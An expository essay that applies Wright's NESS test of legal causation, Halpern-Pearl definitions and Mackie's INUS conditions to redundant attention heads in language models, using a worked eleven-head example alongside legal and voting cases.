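# The NESS Test of Causation Applied to Redundant Neural Network Components

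## Why removing one component can fail to reveal a cause

The NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set," is a test of causation from tort law, which deals with compensation for harm. The legal scholar Richard Wright developed it in a series of papers from 1985 onward. Under the test, a condition is a cause of an outcome if it is a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. The test is most useful when several things contributed to the same injury at once and the injury would still have happened if any one of them had been absent.

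A large language model produces each word by combining the effects of many internal parts, and several of those parts often support the same word. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how models work inside, commonly switch off one part and check whether the output changes. An unchanged output does not prove that the part played no role, and the NESS test gives one account of why.

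### How components add up to an output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and in the simplest setting it outputs the highest-scoring token. Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Attention heads in these layers move information from one position in the text to another, and neurons transform the information at a single position. Researchers also train separate tools that describe a layer's activity as a set of learned features, which are often easier to interpret than neurons. A component here is any head, neuron or feature whose activation (its value on a given input) a researcher treats as one variable.

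Each layer adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream, and the model computes the token scores from the final state of that vector. Each component therefore raises or lowers each token's score. Treating a score as the sum of these contributions is a useful approximation. It is inexact because a normalization step rescales the vector before scoring and early components change what later ones compute. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines the units it studies as components that add to the residual stream.

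The output token depends on how the scores of the possible tokens compare. The margin is the output token's score minus the score of a specified rival, and a component's contribution is the amount it adds to or subtracts from that margin. Gong and colleagues use the prompt "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the correct continuation is "Mary" and the rival is "John". On prompts of this type, OpenAI's GPT-2 small (2019) had a margin of 2.57.

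Researchers test a component by ablating it. They replace its activation with a reference value, which stands for the component's absence, then run the rest of the model as usual and see what changes. In activation patching, the reference value is the component's activation on a different input. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives an example from subject-verb agreement. A researcher runs the model on "The managers", saves one component's activation, and inserts it while the model processes "The manager". If the score of "are" then rises relative to that of "is", the component carried information about grammatical number. Other researchers use the component's average activation, or zero. Mueller considers zero a poor choice unless it is the component's default value, as it is for learned features. The average can also be a poor choice, because it may be a value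 that the component never takes on any input.

### Causal models

Joseph Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a standard way of writing down what depends on what. A causal model consists of variables and, for each variable that the model explains, an equation that fixes its value from the values of others. In his running example a forest catches fire (FF) if lightning strikes (L) or an arsonist drops a match (MD), and each variable is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

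FF = max(L, MD)

An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a constant and leaves every other equation unchanged, so setting MD to 0 describes a world in which something stops the arsonist but the weather stays the same. The actual values are the ones the variables took in the case being studied, before any intervention.

This framework applies directly to a neural network. The prompt is the outside input, the activations are the variables, and the network's computation defines the equations. Ablation is an intervention in Halpern's sense. Interpretability researchers are much better placed than courts to identify causes, since they know all the equations and can rerun the event as often as they like.

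Knowing all the equations doesn't settle what caused what. Halpern says that they describe the effects of interventions but not actual causation, which needs its own definition. He also notes that an event can be a cause in one model but not in a closely related one, because the choice of variables determines which events can be causes. A researcher who represents a whole layer with one variable may get a different answer from one who gives each head its own variable.

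Whether smoking causes cancer in general is a different question from whether it caused Sam's cancer. Interpretability researchers mostly ask the general kind of question. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026), for instance, averages a component's effect over many pairs of prompts for the same task. This average describes the component's usual role, but a head with a large average effect may have contributed nothing on a particular prompt. The NESS test is about a particular case, meaning one prompt with its activations and output.

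### Eleven heads and the but-for test

Suppose that eleven attention heads sit in the same layer, so that none of them receives another's output. On one prompt all eleven are active, and each adds exactly one unit to the margin. Everything else in the model favors the rival token by five and a half units. With Hᵢ equal to 1 when head i is active and 0 when a researcher ablates it:

margin = (H₁ + H₂ + … + H₁₁) − 5.5

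The model outputs its token whenever the margin is above zero, which takes at least six active heads. With all eleven active, the margin is 5.5. Removing any one head leaves ten active and lowers the margin to 4.5, so the model still outputs the same token.

Under the but-for test, the oldest test of causation, an act is a cause of an injury if the injury would not have occurred without the act. Halpern traces the idea to David Hume and describes it as perhaps the most widely used test of actual causation in tort cases. Researchers apply the same test when they ablate a component and check whether the output changes. In the example with eleven heads, the token would have appeared without head 1, so head 1 is not a cause under this test. The heads are all alike, so the same is true of each of the others, and the test identifies no head as a cause. Yet if a researcher removes six of them together,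 the rival token wins.

Halpern describes an election with the same structure, which Mr. B wins by 11 votes to 0. No single voter could have changed the result by voting for the other candidate, but it would be odd to say that nobody's vote had anything to do with the victory.

Whether a head passes the but-for test depends on how the outcome is defined. Every head passes if the outcome is the exact size of the margin, because without that head the margin would have been 4.5, but none passes if the outcome is the token. Real models show the same difference. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), switching off a single GPT-2 feature for a particular name lowered the margin by an average of 0.67 on prompts where that name was correct, but the model was still right on 98% of prompts when fifteen such features were switched off together.

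### Overdetermination and preemption

The but-for test fails in two situations that are easy to confuse. In overdetermination, two or more causes operate at the same time, and each is enough to produce the outcome. In Halpern's example, lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match, and either would have started the fire. In preemption, one cause produces the outcome before a backup can. In the standard example, two children named Suzy and Billy each aim a rock at the same bottle, which breaks when hers gets there ahead of his. Billy's aim was perfect, so the bottle would have broken without her throw. Most people say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't, although neither throw is a cause under the but-for test.

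The two cases differ in whether the removal changes what happens in the rest of the world. Without the match, the lightning does just what it did before, but without Suzy's throw, Billy's rock hits the bottle, which it did not actually do. Halpern shows that a causal model with variables only for the two throws and the shattering cannot represent this difference and treats the children alike. The model must also include whether each rock hit.

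In a network, a researcher can look for the difference between preemption and overdetermination by recording the other components' activations after an ablation. GPT-2 small has a well-known case of preemption. Gong and colleagues report that removing the three heads that mainly write the correct name shifts the margin of 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. The eleven heads in the example all work from the start, and none changes when another is removed, so this is a case of overdetermination.

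### Mueller's argument and its reception

Mueller (2024) argues that methods which test components one at a time will systematically miss redundant causes. In his example, two neurons feed the same downstream component, and either neuron alone drives it nearly to its ceiling. Its activation is only slightly higher when both are active, so removing one changes almost nothing. A researcher who tests the neurons one at a time will find neither, even though the behavior depends on the pair.

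He expects this to be a common problem. A layer contains many neurons, some with similar effects, and developers can prune or distill models without losing much performance, which suggests a good deal of duplication. He also doesn't think a more manageable search justifies missing a few components. Models may encode some kinds of phenomena more redundantly than others, in which case the omissions would make the resulting picture of the model biased as well as incomplete.

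Mueller cautioned that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model in the strict sense, where a group of components has the same effect whether all or only some of them are active. When several components of a network cause one effect, their contributions usually add up, so each makes a measurable difference. The eleven heads are additive in this way, and a researcher who tracks the margin will find every one of them. The larger problem is that a drop in the margin from 5.5 to 4.5 does not show whether the head caused the token. Mueller partly answers this by noting that researchers usually keep only the components whose effect size exceeds a cutoff, which turns a graded measurement back into a yes or no and excludes weak contributors.

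Later work has mostly accepted the diagnosis and looked for better experiments. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) sort the ways in which components combine into AND gates (all inputs must be present), OR gates (any one is enough) and ADDER gates (each input adds its share). They argue that removing components from a normal run cannot recover a complete OR gate, but that starting from a run on an altered prompt and restoring components to their original values can. Mueller had also recommended combining the two procedures. For the eleven heads, however, restoration fails just as removal does. Restoring one head to a run in which all eleven are at zero brings the total to one unit, five short of the threshold. The heads form a sum followed by a threshold, which is neither an OR gate nor a plain ADDER, and neither removing nor restoring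 a single head changes the token.

Other researchers now test sets of components. Gong and colleagues remove a known group of primary heads and then rank the remaining heads by how much their effects grow. They prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from a component that does nothing. Their method requires a known primary group, so it doesn't apply to eleven heads that all have the same role. Vaidyanathan and colleagues score many sets of heads, and in some runs also hold downstream heads at their original values so that they cannot compensate. In their GPT-2 results, backup heads scored higher than primary heads under the standard score (0.74 against 0.14), and primary heads scored higher (1.16 against 0.60) only when the scoring accounted for compensation. The standard scores contradict Mueller's expectation that single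 ablations would find the primary component and miss the backup.

The philosopher Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, agrees that an unchanged output is weak evidence that a component played no causal part. He doesn't consider this much of a problem, because a researcher can rerun the model on the same input and find out whether the behavior was overdetermined. That is true, but the researcher has to test removing components together as well as one at a time. In the example, removing any one of the eleven heads leaves the output unchanged, and the token changes only when six or more are removed together.

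The eleven heads can be switched on and off in 2,048 ways, and in this example simple arithmetic gives the output for each. A full table of these outputs would still leave open whether head 1 was a cause of the token. Head 1 appears to be a cause under the NESS test, because it belongs to groups of six heads that would have been enough to produce the token but would have fallen short without it. But choosing such a group leaves out five heads that were also active, and it is not clear how freely a person applying the test may choose. The definitions of actual cause by Halpern and Judea Pearl instead allow other variables to be set to values they did not take, for example by switching those five heads off. It remains to ask whether each head is a cause, and whether the freedom to choose a sufficient set is as wide as the freedom to suppose that the other heads were switched off.

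## The view that only groups of components are causes

The simplest answer to the puzzle of the eleven heads is to keep the but-for test and apply it to groups of heads rather than single heads. A group passes if the token would not have appeared without it. Any six heads pass, so on this view the six together are a cause of the token, but head 1 by itself is not.

### The case for testing groups

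The claim that six particular heads caused the token implies that replacing their activations, while leaving the rest of the model alone, will change the output. Anyone with access to the model can check this in one run. The claim that head 1 was a cause implies no such prediction about the token unless someone adds a background condition, for instance that five of the other heads were off, when in fact they were on.

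The view also fits how researchers test circuits, the groups of components they think carry out a task. When removing one component has no effect, the natural next step is to remove several, as Gong and colleagues did with the three name-writing heads in GPT-2 small.

Intuitions about overdetermination don't clearly count against the view either. Hitchcock (2007) notes that many authors treat overdetermination as a counterexample to the idea that an effect must depend on its cause. But the philosopher David Lewis, whose 1973 work is the basis for most later definitions of causation in terms of dependence, did not treat it as a counterexample.

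### Modified HP

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a definition that makes the view exact. This is Modified HP, the most restrictive of the three Halpern–Pearl definitions. Let X be one or more variables, x their actual values, and φ the outcome. X = x is a cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: X = x and φ both actually happened.
- AC2: There are alternative values x′ for X, and a set W of other variables (possibly empty), such that φ does not happen when an intervention sets X to x′ and holds W at its actual values.
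- AC3: X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test applied to X. A non-empty W helps with preemption. In the case of Suzy and Billy, AC2 lets us hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle. The bottle then survives if Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw is a cause by itself. No choice of W does the same for Billy's throw, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whatever he does.

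Vaidyanathan and colleagues did something similar when they held downstream heads at their original values. If a backup head was dormant, a researcher can keep it dormant while removing the primary head, which may then turn out to be a cause by itself. The view therefore needs to treat components as a group only when they were all working at once.

AC3 keeps irrelevant material out of a cause. Halpern points out that without it, if dropping a lit cigarette causes a fire, then so does dropping the cigarette and sneezing. By the same reasoning, a network's entire set of components would count as a cause of almost every output the network produced.

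### What the definition implies for the eleven heads

The following derivation applies Halpern's definition to the example. Each head has the actual value 1 and the alternative value 0. If a researcher ablates k heads, the margin becomes

(11 − k) − 5.5 = 5.5 − k

Holding any of the other heads at their actual values changes nothing, since they would have stayed at 1 anyway. The token changes only if k is at least six, so a set must contain at least six heads to satisfy AC2. A set of seven or more contains a smaller set that would also do, so it fails AC3. The causes are therefore exactly the sets of six:

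C(11, 6) = 11! / (6! × 5!) = 462

Each set that includes head 1 also includes five of the other ten heads, so there are C(10, 5) = 252 such sets. The same count applies to every head, so each one belongs to 252 causes, although none is a cause by itself.

The size of the smallest group shows how much redundancy there was. In Halpern's example, lightning is a cause by itself of a forest fire that needs both lightning and a match, but if either would be enough, only the two together are a cause. He says that distinguishing these cases is arguably an advantage of the definition. Similarly, if the rest of the model had favored the rival by 10.5 instead of 5.5, the token would have required all eleven heads, and each would have been a cause by itself.

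The number 462 also depends on the reference value. Suppose the researcher replaces each head's activation with its activation from a prompt where the rival is correct, and that each head subtracts one unit there. Each replacement then lowers the margin by two, so three replacements bring it to −0.5. The causes would be the 165 sets of three, and no set of six would be minimal. AC2 requires only that some alternative value changes the outcome, so permitting a larger range of values can shrink the groups. A report that "these six heads caused the token" is incomplete unless it states what replaced their activations.

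Searching for groups in a real model also takes a lot of computation. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form about 11 billion sets of six. Halpern proves that deciding whether even a single variable is a cause under Modified HP is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every causal model.

Components with unequal contributions raise a different difficulty. In another of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, each company is a cause. If it takes 50, only the two together are a cause. If it takes 80, company A is a cause by itself and company B is not part of a cause, because A's 100 kilograms would have killed the fish without B's 60, which were not enough on their own. Halpern isn't sure what the right answer is when the threshold is 80, and he notes that the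 law would typically count B as a contributing cause.

The same can happen to an attention head. Suppose one head adds ten units to the margin, another adds six, and everything else favors the rival by eight. The second head supplies six of the sixteen supporting units, yet it belongs to no group that Modified HP counts as a cause of the token. Every head in the eleven-head example belongs to such a group because the heads contribute equally, but a weak head alongside a much stronger one may not.

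### Which group is the cause?

Under modified HP, 462 overlapping groups of heads each count as a cause of the token, and nothing about the heads makes one group a better answer than another. All eleven heads together do not count as a cause, because AC3 excludes the full set.

A defender of this view can reply that having many causes is not a problem. Each of the 462 claims is a correct prediction about an intervention, and the sentence "the token depended on every set of six components" expresses them all.

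That reply is correct as a matter of logic, but it disappoints anyone who wanted to single out the heads that produced the token.

Philosophers have had the same argument about elections. Brennan and Sayre-McCord (2014), in *Voting and Causal Responsibility*, compare the views of Richard Tuck and Alvin Goldman, who both hold that a vote can be a cause even when the winner had more votes than needed. For Tuck, the cause is the particular group of votes that settled the election. In a roll call, this is the group that first reaches a majority. If a candidate wins 6,000 of 9,999 votes and 4,000 would have been enough, each supporter has a two-thirds chance of belonging to that group. Goldman counts a vote as a contributing cause if it belongs to any set of votes that was just large enough to win.

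Tuck's approach would give each of the eleven heads a 6/11 chance of being in the decisive group, but there is no decisive group, because the heads work in parallel and the model computes no score until it has the complete sum. Goldman makes a similar point about roll calls in the US Congress, where late votes have the same standing as early ones because officials register no vote until everyone has voted. If the heads are like these votes, nothing singles out six of them as the real cause. But Goldman's solution is to count every individual supporter as a cause, which a defender of the groups-only view can't accept.

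Tuck and Halpern also have different kinds of group in mind. In the election, 4,000 votes were enough to win, but 2,001 abstentions would have been enough to prevent the win, by leaving each candidate with 3,999 votes. Tuck's group has 4,000 members and Halpern's has 2,001, if the alternative to voting is abstaining. For the eleven heads, both numbers happen to be six, so it is easy to confuse a group that was enough to produce the token with a group whose removal would have prevented it.

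### Can a group act if no member does?

When two rocks hit a window at once and either would have shattered it, one can say that each throw was a cause (individualism) or that only the two together were (collectivism). Schaffer uses these terms in *Overdetermining Causes* and defends individualism. In his cases, each event would have produced the effect without the others. None of the eleven heads could have produced the token alone, since one head without the other ten leaves the margin at −4.5. Nor can the heads be divided into two separate groups that were each enough, because that would take twelve heads. Collectivism is therefore easier to defend for the heads than for the rocks.

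An individualist will answer that a group of six adds six units only because each member adds one. *Are Citizens Causally Responsible for Voting Outcomes?* (Nick, 2021) retells a case from Derek Parfit that illustrates the difficulty for the group-only view. The weight of four people on a platform can operate a lift that saves a hundred others from a flooding well. Five people step on, so none of them individually makes a difference. Nick finds it odd to praise the rescuers if there were four but withhold praise because a fifth joined them.

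The same thing happens with the heads under Modified HP. If exactly six are active, each is a cause by itself. If a seventh becomes active, no head is a cause by itself and the causes are the 21 pairs, even though the first six are doing what they did before. A collectivist can reply that whether the output needs a component depends on what else is present. That is a good reply if "cause" describes what the output depended on, but a poor one if it describes what the component itself did.

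One way to avoid the dispute is to describe the effect more precisely. Bernstein's *What Causally Insensitive Events Tell Us About Overdetermination* discusses the suggestion that two rocks jointly cause a particular shattering, because one rock alone would have broken the window with slightly less force. The equivalent for a network is to explain the exact margin instead of the token, but that changes the question and doesn't show that the token depended on each head.

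Yetman points out that a component may have played a part even if removing it changes nothing, which seems to favor individualism. He adds that some training methods are partly meant to encourage redundancy, such as dropout, which switches off units at random. Networks should therefore contain many components of this kind.

A collectivist can accept all of this and still ask how anyone would recognize such a role. If a twelfth head added nothing to the margin, ablating it alone would leave the token unchanged, as would ablating head 1 alone. Group tests distinguish the two heads, because head 1 belongs to 252 minimal groups and head 12 belongs to none. A supposed role that made no difference in any group would be idle. This reply works well for head 12. It is less convincing for the head that supplied six of sixteen units, which clearly affected the margin but which the collectivist must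 still call idle with respect to the token.

### Voters who are never decisive

On the standard view in economics and political science, a vote matters to the result only if it is pivotal, meaning the result would have been different without it. Brennan and Sayre-McCord put the chance of this in a US presidential election at no more than about 1 in 12,500. They use a rescue case to argue that this number matters. Seven coast guards receive two distress calls, one from a ship with 140 people and one from a boat with a single person. The large rescue boat needs a crew of six and the small one a crew of one. Anyone who joins the large boat can claim to be a cause of 140 rescues, and on Goldman's account this includes a seventh crew member. But the seventh person should obviously take the small boat, because that saves one more life.

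The same point applies to someone who wants to change a model's output. A list that names head 1 as a cause might lead an engineer to remove that head, which wouldn't change the output. An engineer who followed the groups-only view would correctly remove six heads. But this doesn't make the list false. Brennan and Sayre-McCord deny that being a cause in Goldman's or Tuck's sense gives a voter much reason to vote, but they don't deny that a voter can be such a cause. A list of the individual heads that took part may be useful to a researcher who wants to reconstruct how the model arrived at a token and doesn't plan to alter it.

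Other voting cases suggest that individual members of a group can be causes too. Someone who voted for Hitler in July 1932 can't excuse herself by pointing out that he would have done just as well without her vote. Nick thinks overdetermination is the main reason recent writers have held citizens responsible only collectively. Nick argues that they didn't need to, because a citizen can make a difference as part of a set, which is enough to make her individually a cause.

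Brennan and Sayre-McCord agree that the voter is responsible, but on their account she is to blame for her political attitudes, for expressing them, and for putting her effort behind a bad cause. They think she would be to blame for these things even if Hitler had lost. Attention heads have no attitudes and support no political causes, so if this account is correct, our reaction to the voter is weak evidence that each head is a cause. Parfit's platform is better evidence because, like the heads, it involves a sum of weights and a threshold.

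### Reading "part of a cause" as "cause"

Halpern calls each member of a group that satisfies his definition "part of a cause", and he remarks that the things people ordinarily call causes often correspond to these parts. According to *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021), Halpern suggested in a 2016 book treating "cause" and "part of a cause" as synonyms when applying Modified HP. If they are synonyms, each of the eleven heads is a cause, because each belongs to at least one of the 462 groups.

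This answers Parfit's platform example and the objection that a group can't act unless its members do, but it also gives up the claim that only groups are causes. Halpern proves that any part of a cause under Modified HP is a cause under both earlier Halpern–Pearl definitions, so the verdict on the eleven heads is no longer in dispute. Beckers shows that Modified HP is equivalent to one formal reading of the NESS idea. All that remains of the groups-only view is the claim that a head counts as a cause because of the groups it belongs to.

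The more generous reading can give implausible results. In one of Halpern's cases, an assassin decides not to poison a man's coffee, a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and the man survives. The antidote isn't a cause of his survival by itself, but the antidote and the absence of poison together are. If each part of a joint cause also counts as a cause, the antidote caused his survival even though nobody had poisoned him. Halpern doesn't find it unreasonable to call the two together a cause, and he suggests ruling out the antidote, if necessary, on the ground that a poisoning would have been abnormal.

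A head that suppresses a wrong name is like the bodyguard on any prompt where nothing promoted that name. A researcher could show that the head is part of a cause only by removing it and also switching on a component that was silent. Under a rule that allows only ablation, the head does not count as part of a cause, as long as the silent component was already at its reference value.

Whether something is a cause or only part of one also depends on which variables the causal model contains. Halpern shows this by adding variables for "lightning only", "match only" and "both" to the forest fire example. In the actual fire, "match only" was false. If we hold it false and remove the lightning, the forest doesn't burn, so the lightning is now a cause by itself. He considers this a strength of the definition, because someone who includes these variables presumably cares how the fire came about.

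The same construction works for the eleven heads. Suppose six downstream neurons each detect a different number of active heads, from six to eleven, and any of them can trigger the token. In the actual run, only the neuron for eleven fired. If a researcher removes head 1 and holds the neuron for ten at its actual value of zero, no neuron fires and the token disappears. Head 1 is then a cause by itself, and so is every other head. If a single variable records the total instead, this result does not follow, because holding the variable at eleven cancels the removal of head 1, and letting it fall to ten still leaves enough for the token. Whether a head is a cause or only part of one can therefore depend on how later layers encode the total, which a researcher can investigate.

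## Wright's test: every necessary element of a sufficient set is a cause

Under Modified HP, a head counts as a cause only as part of a group. Wright's test applies to each head directly, and a head is a cause if it was a necessary element of some sufficient set of actual conditions. The set doesn't have to include every condition that was present, so a condition can qualify even when others would have made up for its absence.

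### From Hart and Honoré to Wright

Schultz, in *Further Ruminations on Cause-In-Fact*, credits the first theories like the NESS test to H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who published *Causation in the Law* in 1959. Their test was largely identical to the NESS test, according to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*. Wright (1985) developed the test in more detail in *Causation in Tort Law* and returned to it in 1988, 2001 and 2011.

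Wright and Puppe (2024), in *Causation*, base the NESS test on John Stuart Mill's "covering law" account, which explains a particular case of causation as an instance of a general law. A full statement of such a law would list all the conditions that together guarantee a result. An act was a cause if it met one of those conditions and all the others were also met.

Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, separates three questions in a tort case: whether the defendant behaved wrongly, whether that behavior contributed to the injury, and how far legal responsibility for the injury should extend. Wright wanted a purely factual test, so the NESS test answers only the second question. Wright also warns that people sometimes use "cause" for anything that contributed and sometimes only for the contributions they consider most significant. The NESS test identifies contributors without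 ranking them.

Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, called Wright's work the most successful and influential in the area in recent years. At the time, most jurisdictions still used the but-for test. Wright (2023), in *Dialogues on Causation with Stapleton*, claims that courts, including the highest courts of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, increasingly use the NESS analysis.

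### Mackie's INUS condition

In *Causes and Conditions*, the philosopher J. L. Mackie (1965) reaches a very similar analysis from a different starting point. He imagines a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that together were enough to start the fire. It wasn't sufficient by itself, because the house would not have caught fire without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right place. It also wasn't necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could have started one. Mackie calls this an INUS condition: an Insufficient but Necessary part of an Unnecessary but Sufficient condition.

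In his notation, A is an INUS condition of a result P if, for some X and Y,

(A and X) or Y

is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither A nor X is sufficient alone. X is the rest of the set that contains A, and Y covers all the other ways in which P can come about.

Each of the eleven heads is an INUS condition of the token. A head is not sufficient alone, but it is a necessary part of a sufficient set of six, and other sets of six are also sufficient. Mackie doesn't treat every INUS condition as a cause. He suggests that "A caused P" often involves the further claim that no sufficient set without A was present on the occasion. This claim is false for every head. For example, 210 of the 462 sets of six leave out head 1, and all 210 were present. On Mackie's analysis, then, none of the heads was a cause.

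Mackie does allow for a certain kind of redundancy. In his example, a cricket team's wicket-keeper, who is also a good batsman, gets injured during a match. He doesn't bat in the second innings, and his substitute drops a vital catch. Either misfortune would have been enough to lose the match, but the injury was part of both, so Mackie says it caused the loss. An early component that all eleven heads needed in order to fire would be a cause for the same reason, even though the heads would not be.

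Wright drops the requirement that no other sufficient set was present. Fumerton and Kress list this among the differences between the two analyses, and it is the one that matters most for redundant components.

### Applying the test to the eleven heads

Any six heads that include head 1 form a sufficient set, because their six units exceed the 5.5 that favor the rival. Without head 1, the other five supply only five units, which is not enough. Head 1 is therefore a necessary element of a sufficient set, or a NESS element, and so a cause of the token. The same reasoning applies to every head, so all eleven are causes.

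The full set of eleven heads is also sufficient, but no single head is necessary for its sufficiency, so the result depends on being free to choose a smaller set. Mackie quotes the philosopher Michael Scriven, who had already remarked that the relevant set does not include all the other conditions present.

Wright's test requires only that a sufficient set with head 1 as a necessary element exists, so it doesn't matter that nothing about the run favors one of the 252 such sets over another. Someone who applies the test doesn't have to claim that the six heads in the chosen set produced the result while the other five contributed nothing. The groups-only view left open which of 462 groups was the cause, but under Wright's test head 1 is a cause whichever set one uses to show it.

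A poisoning case has the same structure. Five people each put one drop of poison in a victim's coffee, and three drops are enough to kill. Fumerton and Kress report that Wright would count this as overdetermination. Each poisoner's drop belongs to six sets of three, so each is a cause of the death, whereas none is a cause under the but-for test. The result doesn't depend on the poisoners' guilt, since it would still be natural to say that each drop contributed if the five had leaked from separate pipes.

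The test also needs a restriction on what can go into the set, which Fumerton and Kress show with an example about a fire and a blue shirt. Let N be a set of conditions sufficient for the fire, and let B be the fact that someone is wearing a blue shirt. The compound fact "either B is false or N holds" does not guarantee the fire by itself, but together with B it does, so B becomes a necessary element of a sufficient set. Fumerton and Kress exclude sets in which a sufficient condition such as N is hidden inside a compound fact. For a network, a simpler restriction is to allow only the actual activations of named components, which rules out such compound facts.

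### A rule for unequal contributions

Real components don't all contribute the same amount. The following derivation applies Wright's test to components whose contributions are positive but unequal. Let T be the smallest total that produces the token, and assume T is above zero. A set of active components is sufficient if its contributions add up to at least T. Components outside the set can be ignored, because a positive contribution could only increase the total. (With opposing components, one would need a rule for what happens outside the set.)

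Take a component that contributes w, and let s be the sum of the other contributions in the set. The set is sufficient with the component if s + w ≥ T. It is not sufficient without the component if s < T. Putting the two together gives

T − w ≤ s < T

A component is therefore a NESS element if and only if some subset of the other active components sums to at least T − w and less than T. The subset can be empty, so a component that can produce the token alone also qualifies.

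For the eleven heads, w is 1 and T is 5.5, so s must be at least 4.5 and less than 5.5. Any five of the other heads meet this condition. A component that contributes nothing is never a NESS element, because s would have to be both at least T and less than T.

The strongest component always qualifies as a cause when the token appears. We can show this by adding up the other active components one at a time. If their total never reaches T, the strongest component was needed to reach it. If their total does reach T, the sum just before that was less than T, and a component no stronger than the strongest one was enough to bring it up to T. The strongest one would therefore have been enough as well. So at least one component is a cause under the NESS test, whereas there may be none under the but-for test.

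### When helping is not enough

Suppose three components contribute 5, 2 and 1, and the model produces the token if the total is at least 4. The total is 8, so the token appears.

| Contribution | Sums the others can make | Sum required | NESS element? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | less than 4 | Yes |
| 2 | 0, 1, 5, 6 | at least 2, less than 4 | No |
| 1 | 0, 2, 5, 7 | at least 3, less than 4 | No |

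Only the component that contributes 5 is a cause. Any set that includes it is sufficient, while the other two together contribute only 3 of the 8 units, which is not enough. A researcher who measured the margin would detect both of the smaller components, but no sufficient set needs either of them, so under Wright's test they are not causes even though they help produce the outcome.

This also settles the earlier case in which one head adds ten units, another adds six, and eight are needed. For the weaker head to be necessary to a sufficient set, the set's other members would have to add at least 2 but less than 8 units, and they can only add 0 or 10. Wright's test therefore doesn't count the weaker head as a cause, even though it supplied six of the sixteen units. The test had to agree with Modified HP here, because when contributions are positive, the NESS elements are exactly the components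 that Modified HP counts as part of a cause. If a component is necessary to a sufficient set, removing everything outside the set leaves the token in place, but removing the component as well changes it. The component must then belong to a minimal group whose removal changes the token. The same reasoning in reverse shows that every member of such a group is a NESS element.

Adding a fourth component that contributes 1 is enough to reverse the result for the 2 and the 1. Now 2 + 1 + 1 makes exactly 4, and none of the three can be left out, so all four components are causes. Individualists can object, as they did about the seventh head under Modified HP, that the component contributing 2 has become a cause only because another component was added.

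The 5-2-1 result depends on there being so few components. Forty components form about a trillion subsets, and unless their contributions follow some regular pattern, the sums of those subsets will lie so close together that many fall between T − w and T even when w is very small. In a real model, nearly every component that supports the token is therefore likely to be a NESS element, even if its contribution is tiny.

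Fumerton and Kress raise a version of this problem for the law. A switchman fails to pull a switch, and two trains collide. The collision would not have happened if someone had been watching the switchman closely, so a fully sufficient set must include the fact that nobody was. Everyone's failure to watch him, including Bill Gates's, is then a NESS element of the collision. They don't think this is a serious defect, because the law has other ways to narrow the list. A court considers only wrongful conduct, and then decides how far responsibility extends. Interpretability researchers have no agreed equivalent of these steps. A list of nearly every supporting component is correct under the test, but researchers would need another way to decide which components matter.

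The word "sufficient" also presupposes determinism. Fumerton and Kress imagine a bomb triggered by the random decay of a radioactive material. No set of earlier conditions guaranteed the explosion, so planting the bomb fails the NESS test, although it was obviously a cause. A similar problem arises when a language model draws its next token at random, with probabilities set by the token scores, because no set of activations guarantees which token is drawn. A researcher can avoid the problem by including the random draw among the conditions, or by defining the outcome as the token having the highest score.

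### The poisoned tea

Preemption is harder for the test than overdetermination. In one of Wright's cases, Victoria drinks tea that Paula has poisoned, but Sharon shoots and kills her before the poison takes effect. Sharon's shot, not Paula's poison, caused Victoria's death. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, argues that the NESS test doesn't give this result because it has no definition of "sufficient."

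Without the shot, the poisoning and the drinking together seem sufficient for Victoria's death, and the drinking alone is not, so the poisoning is a cause. Adding the shot doesn't seem to make the pair any less sufficient. By the test, the poisoning should then still be a cause, which is the wrong answer.

Wright had replied that the poison would be a cause only if Victoria "drank the tea and was alive when the poison took effect." Halpern agrees that this is the crucial fact, but he doesn't see how it affects sufficiency. Once she had drunk the tea, she ended up dead whether or not she was alive when the poison took effect. He adds that it isn't clear where the list of conditions should stop. If some people are immune to the poison, the set must include the fact that Victoria was not, and if there is an antidote, the fact that nobody gave it to her.

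Fumerton and Kress had made a similar objection using two bridges. One bridge collapses and blocks a river, so a ship can't reach port. A second bridge farther along has also collapsed, and would have stopped the ship if the first had not. Wright held that only the first collapse was a NESS element, since the ship never reached the second bridge. Fumerton and Kress reply that the second bridge had collapsed, the ship was below it, and there was no other route. Together with the laws of nature, these facts entail that the ship did not arrive.

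### Lawful and causal sufficiency

The objection about the bridges depends on what Fumerton and Kress call lawful sufficiency. One fact is lawfully sufficient for another if the first, together with the laws of nature, logically entails the second. This relation is much broader than causation. The length of a flagpole's shadow and the angle of the sun are lawfully sufficient for the pole's height, but they don't cause it. A set of conditions is causally sufficient only if it leads to the outcome through a causal process.

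Wright chose causal sufficiency, which the abstract of *Once More into the Bramble Bush* contrasts with "mere analytical or empirical sufficiency." *The NESS Account of Natural Causation* (Wright, 2011) later explained it through causal laws, in passages that *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) quotes. A causal law lists a set of conditions that immediately bring about a result when all of them hold. It includes no condition that the result doesn't need, and it runs only from the conditions to the result.

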